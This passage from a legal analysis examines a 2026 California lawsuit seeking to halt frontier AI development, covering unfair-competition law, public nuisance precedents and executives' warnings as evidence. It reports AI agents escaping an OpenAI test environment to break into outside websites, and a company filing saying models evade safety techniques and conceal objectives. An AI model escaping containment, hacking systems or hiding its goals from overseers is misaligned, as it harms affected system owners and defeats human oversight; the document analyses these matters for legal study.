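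SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow and may not cover an agent that breaks into a website without injuring anyone. Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

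The act sets many rules for how companies must develop frontier models but doesn't require them to get permission to build one. The companies can reasonably argue that rules for releasing new frontier models make sense only if releasing them is legal. They can also point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

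Under *Cel-Tech*, though, that is probably not enough for a safe harbour. A vetoed bill does not permit anything. Requiring a company to disclose a risk does not permit it to create the risk, just as requiring it to report a chemical spill does not permit the spill. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so it is hard to read it as shielding companies from the UCL.

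The companies may have a better argument under *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), in which patients said that a hospital should have warned them about a fee for emergency care. The hospital had followed the state and federal rules on disclosing prices. The California Supreme Court refused to use the UCL to add a further duty, because this would upset the balance lawmakers had struck between clear prices and prompt treatment. The companies could argue that SB 53 strikes a similar balance between safety and innovation. But the emergency room rules were much older and more detailed than SB 53, which lets each company decide most of what its safety plan contains. Even so, a judge who is reluctant to order a freeze could rely on *Capito* without finding that SB 53 permits the companies' conduct.

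The plaintiffs could also base a claim under the unlawful branch on a violation of SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *Lucky Stores* suggests that the nonprofits could sue over a violation of this kind if they could prove it, although the companies would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. But the natural remedy would be an order to follow the safety plan, and a company could obey that order while building more capable models.

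### The link between the practice and the harm

*In re Firearm Cases* (2005) is the other precedent the nonprofits have to get past. A group of California cities and counties, San Francisco and Los Angeles among them, had sued gun manufacturers, distributors and dealers under the UCL and public nuisance law. They argued that the manufacturers supplied dealers whose guns often turned up in crimes, and did too little to supervise them. The trial judge ruled for the manufacturers without a trial. The Court of Appeal agreed, because the cities had no evidence that the manufacturers' business practices had caused criminals to get guns. The judges accepted that the UCL is broad, but required a link between the practice and the harm. They were also reluctant to make policy in a field that legislators already regulated heavily. (Courts sometimes decline for similar reasons to decide UCL claims that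 call for complex economic policy, which is known as judicial abstention.)

How much the gun case helps the AI companies depends on the harm. When a person uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, a criminal stands between the company and the victim, as in that case. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the AI system made a real difference to what the attacker could do. No outside criminal is involved when an AI agent breaks out of a company's own test environment. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the environment in July, so its link to the intrusion is much more direct than a gun maker's link to a robbery.

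The nonprofits still have to identify the practice that caused the intrusion, and Bonta's case may hurt theirs on this point. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed, during its experiments, protections that it builds into its public products. It grants that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely. The companies can cite the state's account of the same incident to argue that the remedy is better testing rather than a freeze on development.

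The plaintiffs would answer that capability and containment can't be separated, since an agent that is better at finding weaknesses is also better at finding them in its own test environment. They have some support from OpenAI itself. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint mentions a report in which the company found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that holds generally, each gain in capability adds to the danger unless supervision improves at least as fast, and the link between development and harm becomes much easier to defend. But this is one company's finding, and the nonprofits would have to show that it also applies to the other four companies' models.

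## Public nuisance

The nonprofits sued only under the UCL, so public nuisance enters the case as the law the companies allegedly broke. Courts have applied this old, flexible doctrine to blocked roads, polluted rivers, brothels and street gangs. It appeals to plaintiffs facing a new danger because they can use it before legislators act.

### What counts as a public nuisance

California enacted its definition of nuisance in 1872. The current text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3479*, includes anything that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property and is "injurious to health", offensive to the senses, or an obstruction to the "free use of property". Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some of them suffer more than others.

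Neither section lists forbidden activities. A court can declare something a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation makes it unlawful, according to Justia's summary of the lead paint case *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). The nonprofits therefore don't need a law against frontier AI. Section 3482 exempts anything done under a statute's "express authority", but SB 53 only regulates frontier development and does not expressly authorise it. This defence would therefore probably fail for the same reason as the safe harbour.

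Three other kinds of claim cover some of the same ground.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Who usually sues |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares | A public lawyer, or a private person with a special injury |
| Private nuisance | An unreasonable interference with the plaintiff's own use of land | The owner or occupier |
| Negligence | A lack of ordinary care that harmed the plaintiff | The injured person |
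| Product liability | A defective product or missing warning that harmed the plaintiff | An injured user or bystander |

If an AI agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's booking system, the hospital could sue for negligence, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 describes as a "want of ordinary care or skill". The hospital would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Product liability fits badly because the developer was testing the agent and had not sold it. In a public nuisance case, the judge would ask whether the community should have to put up with the danger of escaping agents at all, and the usual remedy is to remove the danger. Justia's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 731-736* (2010) shows that county and city lawyers can bring such a case in the name of the people of California.

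### Applying the elements to the two claims

The Associated Press reported two claims, danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. Both must meet the same requirements.

To be a public nuisance, an interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. The California Supreme Court explained both terms in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), when it upheld an injunction against gang members who had taken over a four-block neighbourhood in San Jose. An interference is substantial if ordinary people would find it seriously annoying or intolerable. To decide whether it is unreasonable, the judge weighs the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the activity. This is similar to the balancing test for unfair practices, and the judge would have the same trouble estimating the probability of the harm.

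The health claim depends mostly on harms that have not happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. None of the five incidents at the start of the complaint involves an alleged illness or physical injury. The nonprofits could answer that a serious danger is itself an interference, since people who live beside a badly kept store of gunpowder have a reason to complain before it explodes. But the way gunpowder explodes is well understood, while experts disagree about how, and how easily, an AI system could cause mass deaths.

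One advantage of the property claim is that the alleged break-ins have already happened. Legislators wrote the definition with land and rivers in mind, but public nuisance, unlike private nuisance, does not require an interference with land. It is harder to show that an intrusion obstructed anyone's use of a computer. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had emailed criticism of the company to thousands of its staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim for trespass to its computers because the emails had neither damaged them nor impaired their operation. Trespass is a different legal claim from public nuisance, but the companies can borrow the reasoning. An agent that gets round a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts does not stop anyone else from reading them, though forcing an operator to shut down and rebuild its servers plainly does obstruct their use.

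A public nuisance must interfere with a right common to the public, and injuring many people privately does not automatically do that. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, gives the example of a polluted stream. If the pollution only deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of water for their land, each has a private complaint, but if it also closes a public beach or kills the fish, it interferes with a right that everyone shares.

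The companies will say that a handful of break-ins resembles the landowners' complaints, since each computer system had an owner who could sue. They can add that the reported targets include systems in Australia, New Mexico, Georgia and Philadelphia, so the affected community is scattered and largely outside a San Francisco judge's area. The nonprofits would do better to define the nuisance as the continuing danger to everyone who depends on connected computers, including Californians, although that is harder to prove than a break-in at one website. The comparison with a public beach is reasonable because hospitals, banks and water companies all use the same networks.

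**Causation.** A defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, though it need not be the only one. An early California precedent is *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884). Gold miners were washing away hillsides with jets of water, and debris from many mines filled rivers, flooded farms and obstructed boats. The California Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped one mine from dumping debris in the American River, even though others were adding to the damage. The nonprofits could use the case to argue that each AI company contributes to a shared danger. The case also shows that a judge can stop a profitable industry's central practice. But the mines were all adding debris to the same river system, and the nonprofits would need similarly concrete evidence of what Google, Meta and SpaceX have added to the danger from AI.

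AB 316 stops a company from using its agent's autonomy as a defense, but does not make the company automatically liable. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that a developer may still offer evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault.

### The lead-paint case

*People v. ConAgra* is the nonprofits' most useful modern precedent, because California won a public nuisance case against companies that had made and sold a legal product. The case began in 2000 and eventually covered ten cities and counties. The defendants were Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and ConAgra, which had inherited a paint maker's liabilities. In the first half of the twentieth century, they or their predecessors promoted lead paint for home interiors. As the paint wears, it produces chips and dust that young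 children swallow, and the lead can permanently damage their brains.

A 2006 ruling in the same lawsuit, which ConAgra (2018) reprinted in a petition to the United States Supreme Court, had held that the companies could be liable if they had promoted lead paint for interiors while knowing that this use was hazardous. The judges called such conduct "far more egregious" than making a defective product or failing to warn about one, and compared it to instructing buyers to use a product dangerously. Under this standard, a company was not liable just for selling lead paint or for failing to notice a danger that a careful company would have noticed.

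The trial judge found that all three companies had met this standard, and in 2017 the Court of Appeal largely agreed. The appeals court required actual knowledge of the hazard, but allowed the trial judge to infer it from circumstances, such as what doctors and the industry's trade association knew at the time. The companies had promoted the paint through their own advertisements and the association's campaigns. They objected that the inside of a private home doesn't involve a public right. The appeals court replied that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the public has a right to housing that doesn't poison children.

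The state did not have to trace the paint in any particular house to a particular company. When the companies went to the Supreme Court, California argued in its *Brief in Opposition* (2018) that each had been a "substantial factor" in the nuisance through its "extensive manufacture, sale, and misleading promotion" of the paint. It also argued that they had given the trial judge no factual basis for dividing liability among them.

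The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes, not for compensating poisoned children. The Court of Appeal found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had caused the use of lead paint in homes built after 1950, so it told him to recalculate the sum. The reduced fund covered homes built before 1951, according to the law firm Motley Rice, and came to about $409 million. In 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

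According to Mondaq's *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment*, the ruling departed from the decisions of appeal courts in every other state that had considered the question. The National Organization of African Americans in Housing argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that the ruling would destroy an important limit on product sellers' liability, and cited contrary decisions from Missouri and New Jersey. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so California's trial courts, including San Francisco's, have to follow the ruling unless another California appeal court disagrees with it.

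### How far frontier AI resembles lead paint

The lawsuit most resembles the case against paint makers on the question of what the companies knew. The nonprofits allege, in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), that the companies "knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity". Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. add that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended. The nonprofits can quote the AI companies' leaders, whereas the state had to reconstruct what paint makers knew from decades-old records. However, a general warning about AI does not prove that a company knew a particular system was dangerous.

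Promotion is harder to match to the paint case. The paint makers encouraged customers to put lead on bedroom walls, the use that poisoned children. AI companies promote agents for writing code and doing office work, and none of them advertises agents for breaking into websites. The July attack came from a test inside OpenAI, not from a customer following its advice. The nonprofits can reply that marketing matters in a product case because it connects the maker with what customers do, and that no such connection is needed where the company ran the agent itself. This reply is good for the break-ins but weaker for a future attack by a customer. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a nuisance claim closer to the paint case, since Florida bases it on how OpenAI marketed, promoted, sold and distributed ChatGPT.

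The remedies also differ. Lead paint was already on the walls, doctors could measure the lead in children's blood, and workers could remove the paint. The judge therefore ordered the companies to pay for cleaning up a known hazard. The federal government had banned lead paint for homes in 1978, so no order was needed to stop its sale. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the development of systems that do not yet exist, and *ConAgra* does not directly support that.

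### The special-injury rule

Public entities brought the paint case, but the nonprofits are private plaintiffs. Section 3493, printed in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), lets a private person sue over a public nuisance "if it is specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". Courts have usually required an injury different in kind, not just in degree, from what the general public suffers. If a fallen wall blocks a road, every driver loses time, but a driver whose car the wall crushed has a special injury. The rule prevents thousands of lawsuits over one public problem and leaves most such suits to public officials.

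In the 1994 case *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange*, owners of business property near an airport sued over fuel tanks that they feared might explode. The Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly and ruled against them because the public shared the danger, even if the owners were closer to it. In 2009, however, another appeal court sided with a child with asthma who had breathed second-hand smoke at her apartment complex. It held that people who have suffered a personal injury can sue even if others have been hurt in the same way.

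Some plaintiffs in AI cases easily satisfy section 3493. Michigan Public (2026) reported on five people who allege that men they knew used AI image models to turn photographs of them as minors into sexual abuse material. They are suing the models' makers for public nuisance, among other claims, and each has a severe injury of her own. A company whose servers an AI agent had broken into would also have its own injury. The four nonprofits have lost only staff time. That loss differs in kind from the public's exposure to risk, but the companies can argue that the nonprofits chose to spend the time on a danger everyone shares. *Aetna* accepts staff time as a loss, but under the UCL rather than section 3493.

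The nonprofits may avoid this difficulty by suing under the UCL. Section 3493 limits who may sue over a public nuisance but does not change what a public nuisance is. Under *Lucky Stores*, the cigarette case, a UCL plaintiff can borrow a law that gives private parties no right to sue. California's Penal Code also makes maintaining a public nuisance a misdemeanour, so the nonprofits could avoid section 3493 by borrowing that provision, just as the *Lucky Stores* plaintiff borrowed a criminal law.

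The companies would answer that the words "but not otherwise" make section 3493 an express bar, not merely the absence of a right to sue. Insurance law gives them some support. Private parties cannot sue insurers directly under California's statutory list of unfair insurance practices, and in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013) the state's Supreme Court confirmed that they cannot avoid this limit by basing a UCL claim on the list. The nonprofits probably have the better argument, because voters gave the UCL its own test for private plaintiffs in Proposition 64 without adding a special-injury rule. But the companies have enough support to raise the point in a demurrer.

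### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

A court can enjoin a nuisance that has not yet occurred, but the plaintiff must show that the harm is reasonably certain or at least probable, not just possible. In a 2000 case about a church dispute, a California appeal court wrote that an injunction cannot issue "in a vacuum based on the proponents' fears" about the future. The UCL lets a judge act against a practice that a company only "proposes" to adopt, but the nonprofits still have to prove that the proposed practice would be a nuisance.

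Claims Journal reported that the suit relies both on past incidents and on the potential for future harm. The rule affects these very differently.

There is no doubt that the July hack by OpenAI's agents occurred, but an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, not to punish past harm. If OpenAI proved that it had closed the gap its agents used and that a similar attack was unlikely, a judge could refuse an injunction even after finding that the hack was a nuisance. The victim could still sue for damages, which the nonprofits cannot claim.

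An escape that is very unlikely in any one run can be almost certain over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent escapes in one of every 100,000 runs and a company does 500,000 runs a year. The company should expect about five escapes a year, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. Evidence of this kind would meet any version of the rule that a repeat must be likely. It would justify an order to stop the runs that cause escapes or to contain them properly. To justify the freeze, the nonprofits would have to show that the companies could not contain more capable agents by any measure short of a freeze.

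Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include disasters short of extinction. Even if a judge treated that figure as the risk of extinction, it would fail a test that requires the harm to be probable, because 25% is less than an even chance.

It seems strange, though, that a court could prevent a probable bad smell but not a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. Justice Howard Ryan of the Illinois Supreme Court proposed a different rule in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the court ordered the closure of a chemical waste site above an old coal mine. The majority thought serious harm was highly probable. Ryan agreed with the result but argued that courts should require a lower probability when the harm would be more severe. By that reasoning, even a 1% risk of human extinction would be far too high. But his opinion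 does not bind a California judge, and the standard California formula does not lower the required probability for more severe harms.

The nonprofits would also have to show how much a freeze would reduce the risk, since it would not bind developers outside the suit. Suppose the risk of extinction is 25% without the freeze and 23% with it. In a world of eight billion people, that difference would save 160 million lives on average. But if the freeze let less careful developers take the lead, the risk could instead rise to 27%, and the order would do as much harm as it was meant to prevent. A judge could not tell from Amodei's figure which case is closer to the truth.

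## Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits need evidence that the danger is real and serious, because a judge will not order a freeze on the mere possibility of a catastrophe. Much of the evidence at the start of their complaint comes from the companies themselves. In five paragraphs, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a Google DeepMind paper and a filing Anthropic made to sell shares. Several of the quotations have a narrower meaning in their original context.

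### The statements and their settings

| Speaker | Date and setting | What the plaintiffs quote | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2014, talk at MIT | Building AI is like "summoning the demon" | He was calling for government oversight |
| Altman | February 2015, personal blog | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | He thought other threats more certain to happen |
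| Altman | June 2015, technology conference | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | The line was the first half of a quip about start-ups |
| Altman | October 2016, *New Yorker* profile | He prepares for survival because AI might attack | He also named a man-made virus and nuclear war |
| Musk | April 2023, Fox News interview | AI could bring "civilization destruction" | He said the probability might seem small but was not trivial |
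| Amodei | July 2023, Senate hearing | AI could enable a large-scale biological attack | He was describing what could happen without proper safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025, research paper | AGI could "permanently destroy humanity" | The phrase illustrates what the paper means by severe harm |
| Amodei | September 2025, Axios conference | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | He gave no method for the figure |
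| Zuckerberg | No date in the complaint's main text | Superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" | He gave no probability |
| Anthropic | 10 November 2026, amended share filing | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | The passage concerns the company's own insurance |

The plaintiffs edited Altman's 2016 remark the most. He told the *New Yorker* that he kept supplies for a disaster, and mentioned a deadly virus from a laboratory first, then an attack by AI and nuclear war over scarce resources. The plaintiffs write that he prepares "due to" the risk from AI and leave out the other two dangers. His blog post is also milder in context. Altman ranked superhuman AI first because it could kill everyone, but wrote in the next sentence that other threats, including an engineered virus, were more likely to strike.

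The DeepMind paper is a 145-page plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It defines severe harm partly by example, and gives the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear case. The plaintiffs are right that its researchers found it plausible that very capable systems would arrive by 2030, but the paper proposes ways to make such systems safe.

Amodei's 25% is harder to interpret. In a 2023 podcast he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. He said this combined the risks from failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflict between them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower event. The plaintiffs write that "this threat" includes a biological attack, but they cite a news report of the Senate hearing,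 which took place two years before Amodei gave the 25% figure.

### When an executive speaks for the company

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. California's Evidence Code generally excludes it because the other side cannot question the speaker. Section 1220 makes an exception when one side uses the other side's own words against it, since a party does not need to cross-examine itself. Lawyers call such a statement a party admission, even if the speaker did not confess to anything.

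Under section 1222, a person's statement counts as the company's own if the company had authorised that person to speak for it on the subject. The federal rule is looser and covers anything an employee says about matters within their job. In California, the speaker's rank matters a great deal. In *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America* (1997), an employment case, an appeal court accepted remarks by senior executives as the company's own.

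A chief executive who talks in public about the dangers of his company's technology should easily meet this test. Amodei's 25% estimate would therefore count against Anthropic, and Zuckerberg's concerns would count against Meta if he voiced them while discussing its work. The older statements are less likely to meet the test. OpenAI could not have authorised anything Altman said in the first half of 2015, because he and others founded it that December. He was its co-chairman by October 2016, but his remarks about his emergency supplies concerned a private matter.

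Musk gave his talk at MIT more than eight years before he founded xAI. The Fox News interview is harder to judge, because he had incorporated xAI a month earlier and told viewers he planned to build an AI of his own. Google's DeepMind laboratory published its paper under the laboratory's name and promoted it. Under section 1221, a party that adopts a statement is treated as having made it, which would count against any argument from Google that the paper expresses only its researchers' views.

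The plaintiffs could easily replace the remarks from 2015 with a one-sentence public statement that Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed in May 2023. It called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Altman was running OpenAI by then, and ChatGPT had been on the market for six months.

An admission counts only against the party that made it, so Amodei's estimate does not count against Meta. The plaintiffs could argue that Altman and Musk adopted Amodei's warnings, since both responded favourably when he called for slower AI development in September 2026 (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). That argument would be weak, because a person can support a proposal without accepting every factual claim behind it.

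These rules matter little at first, because a judge ruling on a demurrer does not decide what evidence would be admissible at trial. Later the plaintiffs would need recordings, original documents or witnesses, because a newspaper's account of a remark is itself hearsay. Under section 356 the companies could then show the judge the rest of each passage, including Altman's mention of a virus and Musk's comment about the probability. They could also explain or contradict the statements, because an admission of this kind is evidence but is not conclusive.

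### The argument from admission

The plaintiffs' use of these statements depends on a chain of reasoning, which they leave partly unstated:

1. The people who run the companies have said that their technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. They have a financial reason to play down the danger, so they would not say this unless they believed it.
3. They understand the technology better than almost anyone, so what they believe about it is probably true.
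4. The chance of catastrophe they describe is far too high for any business to accept.
5. The companies cannot control the systems well enough to prevent the catastrophe.
6. Continuing to build more capable systems is therefore unlawful or unfair.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical that anyone could sue over such warnings before a disaster. It helps explain their scepticism that a warning might prove the speaker knew of a risk without proving that the risk exists, how large it is, or that the company cannot control it.

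The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk, and knowledge was essential in the lead-paint case. The companies might reply that talk of danger is also advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. It can also be a way to obtain rules that burden competitors. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of this, and that the company rejects the charge. These suspicions weaken the claim that nobody would exaggerate the danger of their own product. But they make an awkward defence, because a company would have to tell the judge that its chief executive did not mean what he said. Even so, a warning about some future AI is not an admission that the next version of Grok or Gemini is dangerous.

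**Existence of the risk.** The executives are well informed about current systems. Their predictions about systems nobody has built deserve some weight, but much less than their knowledge of what their own engineers have seen. Agreement among rival companies adds only a little, because their leaders have read the same arguments and in some cases worked together. Evidence that the risk exists would have to come mainly from test results and independent experts.

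The warnings help least in showing the size of the risk. The judge could hear Amodei's figure, since courts generally admit a party's opinions as well as its statements of fact, but Amodei gave no method or time period for it. His total also covers very different events. A hypothetical breakdown would be 5 percentage points for AI systems escaping control, 10 for criminals or states misusing them, and 10 for wars or dictatorships that AI helped to bring about. In that case, better containment of agents would reduce only the 5 points, and a freeze on five American companies might leave much of the other 20 in place.

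In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published after the nonprofits sued, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that AI is like a throw of dice, with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic would surely rely on this passage to explain the 25%. The plaintiffs could answer that he wrote it when his company was already a defendant, and that a risk that depends on everybody's choices can still be 25% if people are choosing badly.

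In the statements quoted in the five paragraphs, no executive admits that a company cannot control its systems. Zuckerberg comes closest with his concern about "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence", but he was describing a future task. The plaintiffs quote nobody to support their claim that the companies "know there is no reliable method" of control. The freeze depends on this point more than any other, because if a company knows of a grave danger and can prevent it, the court needs at most to order it to do so.

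### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, using Form S-1. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a filing date of 26 October. The plaintiffs quote the second amended version, from 10 November, two days before they sued.

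The passage they chose was one Nolan had already quoted from the first version. In it, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, the company was telling future shareholders that its own policies might not cover its liabilities. The passage describes how much a catastrophe would cost but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations in the 1950s either, and Congress responded in 1957 by limiting the operators' liability rather than banning the stations.

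A company's statement that its insurers might be unable to pay can still help the plaintiffs. Courts usually prefer to let an injured person claim damages afterwards, and grant an injunction when money would be an inadequate remedy. The statement is some evidence that damages would be inadequate.

Other passages in the first version of the filing help the plaintiffs more than the one they quote in their opening pages. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so misbehaviour inside the company could result in models "operating outside of our intended controls". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors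 include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a further warning that the models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

The companies' best answer is that securities law encourages such language. Officers and directors who sign a registration statement can be liable to investors if it omits an important risk, but investors rarely sue over a warning about something that never happened. Lawyers therefore include every danger they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Most of the section covers ordinary commercial problems. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that despite its length, the section tells the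 public little about the risks to everyone else.

This answer works well for statements about what "could" or "may" happen, but less well for statements about the present, because securities law also punishes false statements. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing a risk as hypothetical when, they alleged, it had already happened. So a company has good reason to be accurate about what it has already seen. Nolan found one such statement in Anthropic's filing, where the company says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned with its intentions may decline as a result.

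Anthropic's statement about a safety technique becoming less reliable is recent, specific and about the company's own products, and it appears in a document that investors can sue over. This makes it far better evidence than a remark about demons. But it is not an admission that Anthropic cannot control its models, since one safety technique can become less reliable without every other safeguard failing. The plaintiffs can also use the statement only against Anthropic, and would need something comparable from each of the other defendants.

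On the day Anthropic filed, Lucas (2026) predicted in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* that lawyers would cite the filing's words about existential risk in litigation. The nonprofits cited the filing 17 days later, but in their opening pages they used its sentence about insurance instead.

### The June 2026 post on AI that builds AI

Anthropic gave a fuller account of one danger, recursive self-improvement. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its share filing. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, a long post about progress towards recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders.

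The post contains much more evidence than the executives' remarks. By May 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

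In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

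Favaro and Clark concluded that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" and might increase the risk that people lose control. They also wrote that it had not arrived and was not inevitable, and described a future in which progress stalls, although they thought that unlikely. The plaintiffs go further, writing that the companies "tell us" they are rapidly approaching a runaway process in which AI becomes impossible to control. A judge could find support in Favaro and Clark's post for the claim that such a process is approaching, but not for the claim that it is certain.

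Other statements fit the plaintiffs' summary better. In May, Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers did not share what they learned about it.

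### Whether a call for regulation helps or hurts the caller

In the June post, Anthropic also argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, Scientific American reported. According to Nolan, however, the company would support a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. In February, it had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued would help nobody.

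By September Anthropic's chief executive had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He called building AI too fast "reckless". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also proposed laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

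These appeals strengthen the case against Anthropic in some ways. They show that the company's leader thought the industry was moving faster than was safe, which is closer to an admission about conduct than any estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be. They also show that a slowdown is feasible, since Anthropic has begun one. His speed limits resemble the nonprofits' second request, a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. A judge might reasonably ask why the company should object to an order requiring what its chief executive says the law should require.

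The company has a good answer. Amodei wants rules for all developers and thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build it first. An order against five American companies would be the kind of one-sided stop that Anthropic said in June it did not support. He also believes that safe AI is possible and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His proposals for outside testing and resident inspectors suggest remedies well short of a freeze. And they ask legislators to act, which fits the companies' argument that a court should not decide the question at all. (The companies may also argue that the Constitution protects appeals to the government.)

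JB Branch, who works on AI policy at Public Citizen, criticized such appeals, saying that technology companies cannot fight "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then ask for help with dangers they created. This is a weaker legal argument than it seems, because a company can oppose one law and support another, and hypocrisy does not violate the UCL. It would help the plaintiffs to show that a company had privately resisted the same safeguards it publicly recommended, because that would suggest the company knew what was needed and chose not to do it.

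Reading every warning as a confession also penalizes companies that publish what they have learned about their models' faults, because it gives their opponents evidence that quieter companies don't provide. Anthropic supplied more of the quotable material than any other defendant, but that could reflect its candour as much as the danger of its products. If a judge gave these statements great weight, lawyers would advise every AI company to say less, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The plaintiffs can limit the problem by using the warnings mainly to prove knowledge, and by asking each company for its internal test results and incident records, which it would have to produce whether or not its executives had spoken publicly.

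## Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Executives' predictions are weak evidence that the companies cannot control their systems, so the nonprofits also rely on what AI agents have already done, and begin their complaint with five incidents. Public evidence supports all five, but the nonprofits draw a much broader conclusion from them, that "there is no reliable method to control" the companies' systems.

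### What counts as a loss of control

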